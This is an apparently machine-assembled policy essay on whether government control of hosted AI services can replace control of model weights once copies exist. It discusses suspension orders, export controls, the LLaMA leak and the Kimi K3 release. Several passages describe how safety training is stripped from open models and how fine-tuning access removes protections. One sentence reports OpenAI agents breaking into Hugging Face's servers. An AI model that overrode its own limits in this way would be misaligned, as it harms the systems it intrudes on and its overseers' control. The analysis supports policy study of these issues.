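# Whether state control over hosted AI services can replace control over model weights once copies exist

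## Weights, copies and hosted services

A government that wants people to stop using an AI model can order the company that runs it to switch it off. If the model runs only on that company's machines, everyone loses access at once. But anyone in another country who has a copy of the model file, and computers able to run it, can keep using the model and pass the file to others. The US government issued an order of this kind in June 2026, when it barred foreign nationals from two models of the American company Anthropic. Anthropic then disabled both models for all its customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

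Writers disagree about how far state control over hosted AI services can replace control over model weights. Some hold that control ends once copies exist, some that services are still worth controlling at that point, and others that states should not rely mainly on either kind of control. They differ over facts, such as how hard a copy is to run, and over what a substitute would have to achieve.

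### What a copy contains

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a study from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour. Training is expensive, and leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence issued by the UK's science department. The resulting weights are stored in a file that can be copied for almost nothing. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware, sometimes a great deal of it, can run the trained model to produce output, which is called inference, without the developer's involvement.

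Running a model takes more than its weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open-weight only if the release includes the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units the model processes), a full description of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. Someone who downloads such a release gets all of these parts, while a thief who takes only the weights has to find or rebuild the rest. That probably takes time but is unlikely to stop anyone skilled enough to have stolen the weights.

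### What a host can do

In a hosted service, the weights stay on the provider's machines. People send requests through an app or a website, and other programs send them through an API (application programming interface). The provider returns only the output. Every request passes through equipment the provider controls.

The provider can therefore refuse a request, log it, ask who is making it, change the model overnight or cut the customer off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), which proposes tightening access rules as models grow more capable, adds rate limits, anomaly detection and abuse investigations to this list. Providers do use these powers. For example, Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable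 to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anthropic also required 30-day retention of customer data for its Fable 5 model so that it could study attempts to get around the safeguards. When a host fixes a fault, every user gets the fixed model, whereas a developer that has published its weights can only offer an update, which users may ignore.

These powers do not reliably block sensitive material. Researchers at the Law Reform Institute asked publicly available models from four American developers for technical information about defence articles, using plain questions and no tricks. They report in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* that every model produced information in at least one category that US arms export law would likely control. They did not build anything to check whether the answers were right, so it is unclear how useful the information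 was. Refusals can also block legitimate work. After OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the central repository for published models, Hugging Face used open-weight models in its investigation because the safeguards on advanced closed models had blocked the work, CBS News reports.

Someone who runs a copy on their own hardware doesn't have to allow any of this. Toh and Jain write that the developer loses each power "with respect to that copy" but keeps all of them over its own service. Filters, logs and account checks run on the provider's servers, so a copy comes without them. A trained tendency to refuse harmful requests is part of the weights, so the copy includes it, but the holder can train it away. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing.

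Contract terms do little to restore control once copies exist. Özcan and colleagues mention the allegation that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade. Monitoring is nearly as weak. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that once people have downloaded a model, the developer has no central point from which to see what they do with it. A developer can watermark the output or fingerprint the weights, though both are harder to sustain once the weights are out. It can also watch modified versions on public hosting sites, or infer patterns of misuse from abuse of comparable hosted models. The framework treats all of these as partial signals that still leave the developer unable to see some uses of the model.

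### Who holds the weights

In the developer-only case, nobody but the developer has the file, however many people use the service. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model (train it further on their own data) without giving them the weights. Customers can abuse fine-tuning access too. Toh and Jain cite a team that used a closed model's fine-tuning interface to remove its protections, but add that the provider can detect such an attack and revoke access.

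In the few-holder case, a handful of outsiders have a copy through theft, leak or licence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Thefts may have gone unreported, however, since neither thief nor victim has much reason to announce one, and the report cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. Unlike a thief, a cloud company that runs the model under contract is easy to identify and locate and has something to lose, so a state can send it the same order that it sends the developer.

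Once a model's weights are published, anyone may download them, and nobody can recall them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) repeats a list of five properties that distinguish such models. Users gain broader access, more scope for customising, and the ability to adapt and run the model locally. The developer can no longer rescind access, or monitor or moderate use.

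A model's weights can spread from the developer to a few other holders and then to the public, and this cannot be reversed. Any one holder can make the weights public by uploading them.

Distillation differs from copying weights because it trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student's owner never has access to the teacher's weights. The student has different weights and imitates the teacher, so it may match it on some tasks and fall short on others. Distillation requires a large number of the teacher's outputs. If they come from a hosted service, the provider can look for accounts collecting outputs in this way and close them. Someone who has stolen the weights doesn't need the service, so closing accounts wouldn't stop them from using the model.

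### The levers and their targets

Several measures that states apply to AI services come from export control. An export control is a law that requires government permission before certain goods, software or technical information go abroad. A licence grants that permission for a stated transfer to a stated recipient. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian technology with military uses. The EAR also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, called a "deemed export". According to Just Security, a transfer to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, the same transfer to a South African in the United States may count as a deemed export, and the law may prohibit the same transfer to a Russian in Russia.

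Hosted models fit this scheme badly. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that traditional controls assume an item moves between jurisdictions, whereas the weights of a hosted American model stay in the United States and only access to its capability crosses the border. It is still debatable whether existing law clearly makes such access an export. Access-based measures, which work through the service, are nonetheless simple to describe.

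| Lever | Who must act | Whom it shuts out | Main weakness while the service runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | The provider | All customers, or a named group | Legitimate users lose the model too |
| Customer licensing | The provider, which needs permission to serve certain customers | Customers without approval | An approved customer can pass on what the model produces |
| Identity checks | The provider, and each user who must register | Anonymous users and those who fail the check | False papers and borrowed accounts |
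| Blocking by country or nationality | The provider | Users in a given place or with a given citizenship | Users can disguise both |

An order that restricts only some nationalities can become a much broader one if the provider can't verify its users' nationality. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) attributes Anthropic's worldwide shutdown in June to the company's inability to do this in real time for each user.

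All four levers need a company that stands between the user and the model. So does the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a bill that would make suspension a standing power and was still in committee in the US Congress on 26 November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that covered companies would have to keep the technical means to stop their systems, that the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a reported incident, and that defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. The bill would apply to a system only if its training cost more than $100 million in computing and an operator that offers it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Someone who runs a stolen copy for private purposes does not meet that description, and a developer that gives its weights away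 and earns little from them probably would not either.

States can also restrict access to computing power rather than to hosted AI services. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A rule in force since 19 November 2026 departs from that advice. It requires a licence when data centres use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau, China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unlike the four service levers, such a rule can affect someone who holds a copy of the weights and rents machines to run it.

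### Four tests of a substitute

Control over model weights serves several purposes, and control over hosted services may serve one of them well and another not at all. Four tests distinguish these purposes.

- Denial: does the lever keep the capability from a determined actor, one with money, skill and a reason to persist?
- Mass use: does it reduce the number of people who use the capability, even if the determined few still get it?
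- Delay: does it postpone the day when others have the capability, long enough for defenders to use the time?
- Oversight: does it let the state see who uses the model and for what, and withdraw access afterwards?

Denial and mass use need separate tests because a measure can limit mass use without denying the model to everyone who wants it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, when sites such as GitHub or Hugging Face take a model down, casual malicious users face a significant barrier, but motivated ones can still obtain a copy that somebody has stored or uploaded elsewhere. That might satisfy a state worried about widespread amateur fraud, but it would not satisfy one worried about a foreign intelligence service.

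Suppose, then, that a state orders the developer of a capable model to suspend its service for everyone from this evening.

When only the developer has the weights, the order achieves nearly everything that control over the weights would. It stops the app, the API and every product that other firms have built on the API. It shuts out foreign agencies as well as students, but an agency could still steal the weights afterwards, so the order's effectiveness depends on the developer's security. The delay lasts until somebody else trains a comparable model or the state lifts the order. The effect on oversight is mixed, because all users lose access but the provider can no longer see what they are doing, and some of them will have moved to a rival.

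When only a few others hold copies of the weights, an order shutting down the hosted service still ends mass use of the model. The state can extend the order to a licensed holder within its jurisdiction, but a thief with adequate hardware can keep running the model without the provider's filters or logs. The thief is likely to be the kind of actor the state wanted to stop, so the order fails where denying access matters most. The state also cannot oversee the thief's use, and may not even know that the copy exists. The order still keeps the model from everyone without a copy until a holder publishes the weights.

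If the weights are already public, the order closes only one of many ways to use the model. Other hosts may offer it, and the state has to find and order each of them, while those abroad can ignore the order. People who run the model on their own machines are unaffected. The order therefore fails to deny access to the capability and hardly delays it. It may still reduce mass use, because many users have neither the hardware nor the patience to run a model themselves, but the size of the reduction depends on how many hosts comply. Oversight may get worse, because only the developer's service kept logs and could close accounts, and the order sends its customers to hosts that may do neither.

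Distillation complicates even the case where only the developer holds the weights. Suspending the hosted service stops a distiller from collecting more outputs, which may leave an unfinished student model incomplete. But a finished student runs on its owner's weights, and an order that names the teacher model does not cover it. To act against the student, the state would first have to show that it was distilled from the teacher, and methods for telling whether one model descends from another are still being researched.

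## The view that control is lost once weights are copied

Some writers hold that suspension, licensing and other access-based controls work only while nobody outside the developer has the weights. Their argument depends on how computer files work, not on any country's law, so it applies to stolen and leaked models as well as published ones.

### The argument

Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice, whereas the owner of a stolen machine knows that it is gone and can demand it back. Getting one copy of the weights back proves little, because the holder may have made others. A court can order the holder to delete the weights, but to check compliance it would have to search every disk the holder might have used. Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, fits on one ordinary hard disk, since it takes up about 1.4 terabytes according to Digital Trends' *China’s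 Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*.

Copies also spread faster than governments act. The AI reporter Tony Peng, quoted in Tech Policy Press, says that people share published weights around the world "in minutes". That is exaggerated for the largest models, since 1.4 terabytes takes about three hours to download at one gigabit per second. But few governments could draft and serve an order in three hours, and everyone who finishes the download can share the file.

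Anyone with a copy of the weights, including an attacker, can run the model without permission, because the developer has no account to close. Hugging Face did this for a legitimate purpose when it investigated the break-in by OpenAI agents. The open-weight model it turned to was Chinese and ran on Hugging Face's own systems, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*, so no provider could block the work.

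The holder can also remove the model's safeguards. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face carries thousands of versions of advanced models from which someone has deliberately stripped the guardrails. Hundreds of them derive from gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI had delayed releasing in July 2025 to run extra safety tests. In their longer study, Özcan and colleagues point out that users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they train a model further for a harmless purpose. The Tech Policy Press article objects that people can strip safeguards from closed models too, but the provider of a closed model can still revoke access.

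Only the person who holds a copy of a model logs what it does. Anthropic banned Claude users over biological weapons, and CBS News notes that the company's oversight helped expose them. Anthropic would not have had that oversight if those users had run a copy at home.

Finally, a recall can't reach the copies. Car owners respond to a recall because they want safe brakes, but someone who keeps a model in order to misuse it has no reason to hand it over. There are also too many holders for any state to track down. Alibaba's Qwen models have passed one billion downloads and form the base of roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Downloads overstate the number of holders, since one user may download the same file many times, but even a small fraction of a billion would be too many.

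A suspension therefore restricts only people who still depend on the provider. R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, a defence of open models from an American think tank, asks whether gating one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. If copies exist, the argument supports the second answer. People who expect to be cut off can also obtain a copy in advance, so suspension is probably least effective against those with the most reason to fear it.

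### Who accepts it

Özcan and colleagues write that "Open-weight AI models come with no undo button." Khawam starts from the same premise in a September 2026 article in the online journal Lawfare, writing that "once model weights are published, developers lose control", but he argues that export controls can still work at certain chokepoints. *Off to Cause a Kerfuffle*, from the newsletter Dog Shirt Daily, which summarises Lawfare articles, gives two examples from his argument, the supply of computing power and services that help users customise models. Someone with a copy of the weights may need both repeatedly, often from companies that a state can identify, whereas the weights have to change hands only once. Khawam thinks controls on the weights themselves face legal and practical obstacles, and he expects open-weight models to remain widely available whatever the United States does.

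Companies that disagree about much else in this debate agree that developers lose control of weights once they are released. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a statement the company published in July 2026 that released weights "cannot be withdrawn" and are very difficult to guard or monitor. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Nvidia, Meta, Hugging Face and many other companies also signed, argues against a ban but accepts that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. The letter is better evidence than Amodei's statement because its signatories had good reason to play down the loss of control, whereas Anthropic sells access to closed models and its position could reflect self-interest.

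The signatories and Amodei disagree about whether losing control is worth it, even if they agree that the loss is permanent. The signatories think openness helps defenders find and fix weaknesses, and that closed models carry their own dangers because outsiders can't see them fail. Amodei doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, particularly in biology, where he fears an attack could be quick to prepare while a defence takes years.

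### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights to researchers who applied for access and accepted a licence for non-commercial use. Meta was trying to keep the number of holders small and to choose them itself.

The arrangement lasted about a week. Someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and they spread through BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also send pieces of it to others. Meta asked sites to take down copies and download tools, but the weights stayed in circulation. Hobbyists were soon running the smaller versions on laptops. In July 2023 Meta itself published the weights of the successor, Llama 2.

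Meta had vetted the people who received LLaMA, but a single unauthorised upload defeated the vetting. A state could not have intervened by ordering Meta to suspend a service, because Meta was distributing weights to researchers rather than running LLaMA as a public product.

The LLaMA leak is good evidence that a developer can't withdraw copies, but it is a poor guide to how much harm a leak would do today, because LLaMA was far less capable than the models that governments worry about in 2026.

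### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a company based in Beijing, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July, according to Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses 104 billion at a time. Anyone can download K3 from Hugging Face, run it and modify it, but outsiders can't fully reproduce its training because Moonshot did not publish all of the training data.

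The Beijing Daily report *月之暗面正式开源Kimi K3，人人都可下载部署* (2026) quotes Moonshot as saying that everyone can now download and deploy the model, whether for internal research or in products for the public. Moonshot also released software that helps others run K3 efficiently, including a communication library and tools for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Outside operators therefore received much of what they needed to offer K3 without Moonshot's help.

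An order closing Moonshot's API after 27 July could not have withdrawn any of this. No state is known to have issued such an order, though American officials were reportedly considering sanctions and other measures.

An order could have achieved more before 27 July. For eleven days after the announcement, people could try K3 but not download it, and the Chinese government could have ordered Moonshot not to release the weights. The United States had no such direct authority over a company in Beijing. It could threaten penalties, but it depended on Moonshot or the Chinese government to stop the release.

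The dates are clearer than how much capability the world lost control of. K3 scored close to leading American models on Moonshot's benchmarks, but The Decoder reports that its cyber capabilities were far behind theirs in an independent British test. A state worried mainly about cyberattacks would have had less reason to stop this release than the headline scores suggest. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that Moonshot had since released the weights of a newer model.

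### SB 1047's shutdown clause

California's legislature ran into the same limit when it tried to legislate a shutdown duty. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that tracks media law, this meant stopping the training of a covered model, the model itself, and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". The duty did not extend to copies outside the developer's control.

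A company could thus have met the shutdown duty in full while a thief went on running its model. It is hard to see how the drafters could have closed this gap, because no developer can promise to switch off a copy on a stranger's machine. A duty to do so would have amounted to a ban on publishing weights, since no developer that published them could have met it.

The bill dealt with escaped copies by other means. Before training began, developers would have needed safeguards against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification, according to Inside Global Tech. The bill would also have required them to report any theft, inadvertent release or escape of weights to the state's attorney general as a safety incident. Reporting would have alerted the state to an escaped copy but would not have recovered it.

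### Protecting weights and deciding before release

If copies can't be recalled, a state that wants to control a model has to act before anyone else has a copy. It has to prevent the theft of closed weights and decide, before a developer publishes weights, whether to allow it.

An American rule of January 2025 shows how demanding it can be to protect weights. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, it covered closed models above a set level of training compute. In much of the world, their weights could be stored only in data centres that met strict standards for cybersecurity, physical security, staff vetting and independence of supply. Physical security and staff vetting matter because an employee who copies weights to a disk can do as much damage as a hacker. The government rescinded the rule within months.

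The size of model weights makes them harder to steal unnoticed over a network. Text answers need little bandwidth, so a developer can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold a model. At ten megabits per second, a 1.4-terabyte file would take about thirteen days to transfer, which leaves time to notice the theft. A thief may be able to shorten the transfer by compressing the file, and the limit does not stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building.

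A suspension order is only as effective as the developer's security, so a state that relies on such orders should care a good deal about that security and can't assume it will hold. The industry letter also warns that attackers can breach closed models, though its signatories offer this as a reason for openness rather than for better security.

The case for deciding before release is that a developer can publish withheld weights later but can't take back weights it has already published. When nobody knows how dangerous a model is, waiting keeps both options open. Researchers and businesses go without the model in the meantime, and this loss is greatest when the model turns out to be harmless. The argument therefore justifies testing and some delay more easily than a permanent ban.

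Özcan and colleagues propose tiers with stricter conditions for more capable models. In some high-stakes fields, only verified users could get the weights, and only for approved purposes. The LLaMA leak is a reason to be cautious about verified access, since verified users can leak weights too. Amodei wants mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks, but only for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. He has said that Anthropic never advocated a ban on open weights.

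Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested it by training it for malicious tasks, on the assumption that others would try the same. The company published the model after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. This is a better test than checking whether the unmodified model refuses harmful requests. But OpenAI judged its own work, and DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations, as Özcan and colleagues recount. A developer's restraint achieves little if a rival publishes an equivalent model. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, with China taking part.

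### From "cannot be recalled" to "cannot be influenced"

Özcan and colleagues write that released models cannot be "recalled or contained". Recalling a model means getting existing copies back, and the evidence that nobody can do this is about as strong as evidence in this field gets. Containing a model means limiting how far it spreads and what people do with it, which is a matter of degree. The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a model cannot be contained because it cannot be recalled, since a person can have a copy that nobody can take away and still need other people to use it.

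Sharma, a law professor who accepts that vendors "surrender their leashes once the weights ship", gives several reasons why influence survives. K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot's revenue from its own API has reportedly tripled since the model's release, which suggests that many customers would rather pay for a service than run the free weights. An adopter who wants to keep up also depends on the next release, which the developer can withhold or a government can forbid. For example, people who downloaded K3 in July can keep it, but the download gave them no right to K3.1 Pro in November.

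A state can also put pressure on the holder. In 2025 Malaysia announced a national AI system that ran DeepSeek, another Chinese open-weight model, on Huawei chips. Sharma reports that it retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. Malaysia could have kept the weights, since the United States had no way of deleting them. The episode shows that a government with a copy may still change its public plans when a powerful partner objects, but it doesn't show that Malaysia stopped using the model.

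Defenders of the irreversibility argument have a good answer to much of this, which is that licences, paid services, updates and diplomatic pressure work best on organisations that have something to lose. Amodei argues that a proposed ban on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A criminal group with suitable hardware can ignore the licence and may not need the next release. Withholding updates also does little about some dangers. An old model may lose its commercial value within a year, but if it can help someone make a pathogen, it can still do so after a better model appears.

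Khawam's chokepoints are a stronger reply because they don't depend on the holder's good behaviour. Someone who steals the weights of a very large model may still have to rent the machines to run it, and a supplier can refuse a customer who would never obey a licence. How well this works depends on how much computing power a copy needs and how many suppliers would have to cooperate. If a dangerous model runs on equipment the holder already owns, control over rented machines won't stop its use.

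## The view that services still matter

Some writers accept that nobody can recall a published model but still want states to control the services around it, because most people rely on companies to find and run the model. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, makes this case in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), about an American safety review programme that apparently leaves out open-weight models. He calls a general ban on such models "a terrible idea" but wants the government to review them as it reviews closed ones, and thinks a review is ineffective unless the state can ban a model that fails.

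MacCarthy believes the state could enforce a ban on a model. People who wanted the model would have to get it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on the servers of a cloud company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these. The model would survive underground, but he expects ordinary companies and users to find it about as attractive as stolen credit cards. He thinks the main enforcement problem is facilities and customers outside American jurisdiction. To address it, he proposes cooperating with China, which already works with the United States against child abuse networks and online scams. To give China a reason to cooperate, he would also require any model sold in the United States to comply with American safety rules.

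Some people can get and run a model without relying on a hosting company. LLaMA spread through BitTorrent, which has no central company for a state to give orders to, and some people own hardware that can run a large model. A ban would close the easiest sources but leave others. It might also fail in court, since Sharma doubts that a true download ban would be lawful in the United States.

### Guns, pirated films and abuse images

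MacCarthy responds to the objection that only bad actors would use banned models by arguing that governments ban guns, copyright infringement and child abuse images even though some people ignore those bans. He is right that a ban can be worth having even if it doesn't stop everyone, but some of his three examples resemble model weights more than others.

Guns are the least similar to model weights. Each gun has to be manufactured, and when the police seize one, fewer remain in circulation, whereas seizing one copy of a model's weights hardly matters.

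Copyright is a closer comparison because it also deals with files. Piracy persists, but many people pay for streaming because it is easier. Copyright law can work despite leaks because each pirate costs a film studio little. AI-assisted fraud is similar, so a ban that halved the number of people committing it would do a lot of good. This reasoning fails for pathogens, because one person who succeeded in making one with AI could cause the disaster that the ban was meant to prevent.

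Bans on child abuse images work through hosts, as MacCarthy's ban would, but have advantages that a ban on a model would lack. Hardly anyone has a lawful reason to hold such images, and most countries outlaw them, whereas a capable model has many legitimate users and its developer's home country may be proud of it. Hosts can also recognise known images by their digital fingerprints. They would need subtler methods to recognise a banned model, because its file changes whenever someone compresses it or trains it further.

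### Convenience

People who could download a model often pay someone else to run it. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), which draws on request logs and other data from late 2025, observes that production users often reach open-weight models through hosted APIs. One reason is that AI chips have limited memory, which *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading* (2026) identifies as a key barrier to running models in-house.

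Even customers who want a customised model may leave it with a host. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* cites Fireworks, a company that runs open models for others, as saying that it processes more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, over 95% of them from models specialised on customers' own data. Constellation expects businesses to adopt open-weight models faster than they learn to run them, though it offers this as a hypothesis.

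One objection is that the people a state fears most have the least need for a convenient service. An intelligence service can buy the hardware, and a well-funded criminal group can rent it under a false name. MacCarthy answers that bad actors would not necessarily find banned models easy to get, which is more convincing for amateurs than for organised groups. Some dangerous users do choose convenience. The accounts that Anthropic banned over biological weapons belonged to people who had used a monitored service although open models were available. But a host can catch only its own customers, and nobody knows how many others chose a private copy because they expected to be watched.

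The convenience of hosted services can also change. *Multi-GPU MoE Inference* lists privacy and uncertainty about the price and availability of APIs among the reasons for self-hosting, or running a model on one's own infrastructure. A state that often suspends services gives customers another reason to self-host, including customers it wanted to keep on those services.

### Monitoring by hosts

A company that runs someone else's open-weight model has the same powers over its customers as a developer that hosts its own. This matters most for models that people have modified. MacCarthy describes a test by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open-weight model without guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, though MacCarthy does not say whether the answer was correct. A host could have refused to run that version or blocked the question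 before it reached the model.

Hosts might not use these powers unless a state makes them. According to *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to more than 60 providers, sorts about 0.25% of prompts by topic, and only for users who have opted in. It does this for market analysis rather than to catch abuse. The providers may run their own checks, but a customer who dislikes one provider's checks can often find the same open model at another.

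Customers already have reasons to shop around among hosts. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* estimates that doing so could cut the cost of one Qwen model by 37.8% compared with the official service. A monitoring duty would therefore have to cover nearly every host that customers can easily reach, or strict hosts would lose business to lax ones.

### The frozen copy

A downloaded copy of the model weights stays the same while the developer keeps improving its service. Sharma argues that a country becomes dependent because it doesn't have the next release.

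Sharma draws a comparison with telecoms. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in state credit for a national network, without asking it to liberalise its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power that it later split a follow-on contract between ZTE and Huawei to win some back. Sharma thinks the supplier had power because customers had to return to it.

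The decline of Meta's Llama models supports her up to a point. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Llama's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, as Chinese models replaced it. The data cover only the ten most-used open models each month, so zero means that Llama had dropped out of the top ten. Yet in February 2026, Meta's models still accounted for 11% of new derivatives, which are models made by adapting an existing one. Many developers who work with the weights themselves were therefore still using Meta's models after users of hosted services had switched to others.

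People who hold a copy can also improve it themselves. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report that counted 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. Further training can fit an old model to a particular task, but the result is unlikely to match a new generation of model that a large company trained with far more computing power.

Sharma calls the dependence "shallow" for now, because a ministry using a Chinese supplier's model can retrain on an American one next quarter. Withholding the next release would therefore put little pressure on users unless rival developers withheld theirs too. Withholding it would also affect only people who need an up-to-date model, and someone making a pathogen may not need one. An attacker who targets well-defended networks is more likely to, since defenders keep fixing the weaknesses that an old model can find.

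### What businesses need

A business that relies on a model may want technical support, a contract that sets out who pays when something goes wrong, and connections to the software it already uses. A weight file provides none of these. Mozilla's 2026 report on open-source AI, which draws on a survey of 1,494 developers (Carey, *Mozilla Report*), found that businesses still favour proprietary systems because open ones are harder to deploy, support and govern (Shrivastava, 2026, *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*). Mozilla campaigns for open models and urges firms to be "owners, not renters", so it had little reason to exaggerate the difficulties.

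Mozilla also estimates that open models handle 20% of tokens but earn only 4% of revenue, and the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) repeats the estimate. Low prices explain part of the difference. But Aubakirova and colleagues found that models priced 10% lower had only about 0.5–0.7% more use, which suggests that many customers pay for quality or reliability.

Legal risk also gives a state leverage over businesses. National Law Review warns companies exposed to American export controls that dealing with a Chinese model could put them in violation. A cautious firm may therefore stop using a model even though it could easily keep running it.

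Cost can outweigh such worries. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*, the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive says the switch saves millions. Lindy left a closed model but may still depend on a host, since it could be paying another company to run DeepSeek.

### What the usage figures measure

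OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model processes, and writers often cite its data to show how widely people use Chinese models. Two of the figures below come from weekly rankings reported in ITC.ua's *Китайские ИИ-модели захватили 61% глобального рынка* and Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). A third comes from an analysis of a year's data in Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*.

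| Period | Chinese share | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 to November 2025 | 13% on average | All tokens, counting only open-weight Chinese models | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| January 2026 | 72.7% | Tokens of the ten leading open models | Lambert and Brand |
| Late February 2026 | 61% | Tokens of the ten most-used models | ITC.ua |
| July 2026 | Nearly two thirds | All tokens | Journal du Net |
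| Week to 22 November 2026 | At least 53% | All tokens, counting only the six Chinese models in the top nine | Yicai Global |

The growth is real, but the Chinese share depends a good deal on which total is used. The ten leading models processed 8.7 trillion tokens in the February week, while the whole platform processed 12.1 trillion. The Chinese share of the larger total was at least 44%. National Law Review nonetheless gives 61% as the share of all OpenRouter tokens in mid-2026. The Chinese share also differs from the open-weight share, because open-weight models from other countries averaged another 13.7% of tokens in the first period.

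None of these figures can show how much use is self-hosted, because they count only tokens that went through a hosted service. OpenRouter also misses much hosted use. Yicai Global points out that its data exclude developers' own APIs, cloud platforms and consumer apps. Fireworks alone claims a daily volume equivalent to 280 trillion tokens a week, while all of OpenRouter handled 210 trillion in the November week.

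The gap is probably widest for small models, which can run on ordinary computers. Aubakirova and colleagues found that small models were losing share on OpenRouter. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a Mozilla.ai blog post, objects that people may be running them locally, where OpenRouter can't record their use. The objection is sound, although the post also promotes a tool for tracking such use.

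Download counts do include models that people run themselves. Lambert and Brand counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models from Hugging Face by March 2026, compared with 723 million of American models. But these totals include every request for a model file, so automated software tests inflate them, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to thousands of staff adds only one download. About three quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than ten billion parameters, far smaller than the models that worry governments most.

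Lambert and Brand say that other measures of use show the same trends as downloads. One exception is a Xiaomi model released in December 2025, which had 27.2% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter by January without a matching number of downloads.

Company claims need more caution. Fortune (2026) reports Alibaba's claim that its Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months and have more than 300,000 derivatives. But Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives in the report that Constellation quotes. Alibaba's count may include other platforms.

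Research papers offer a measure of model use that doesn't depend on router data or download counts. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that 44.0% of the 2026 papers that relied on a single model family used an open-weight one, and half of those used Qwen. But researchers have unusual reasons to want weights, and some may have used the models through an API. A survey of where organisations run each model would be more useful. Without one, it is hard to say what fraction of a model's users would lose access if every host within a state's reach dropped it.

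### Which tests the view passes

The view that services still matter is strongest for mass use. Closing the main hubs and hosts would shut out many casual users and deter businesses that could run the model themselves. The evidence supports the claim that closures would reduce use, but it doesn't establish by how much.

The view that services still matter fails the test of denial, because MacCarthy shows only that a ban would make a copy harder for a determined actor to get, not that it would be hard enough to stop them. The view has some support on delay, but only for capabilities that nobody has published yet, since a state may be able to hold up the next release.

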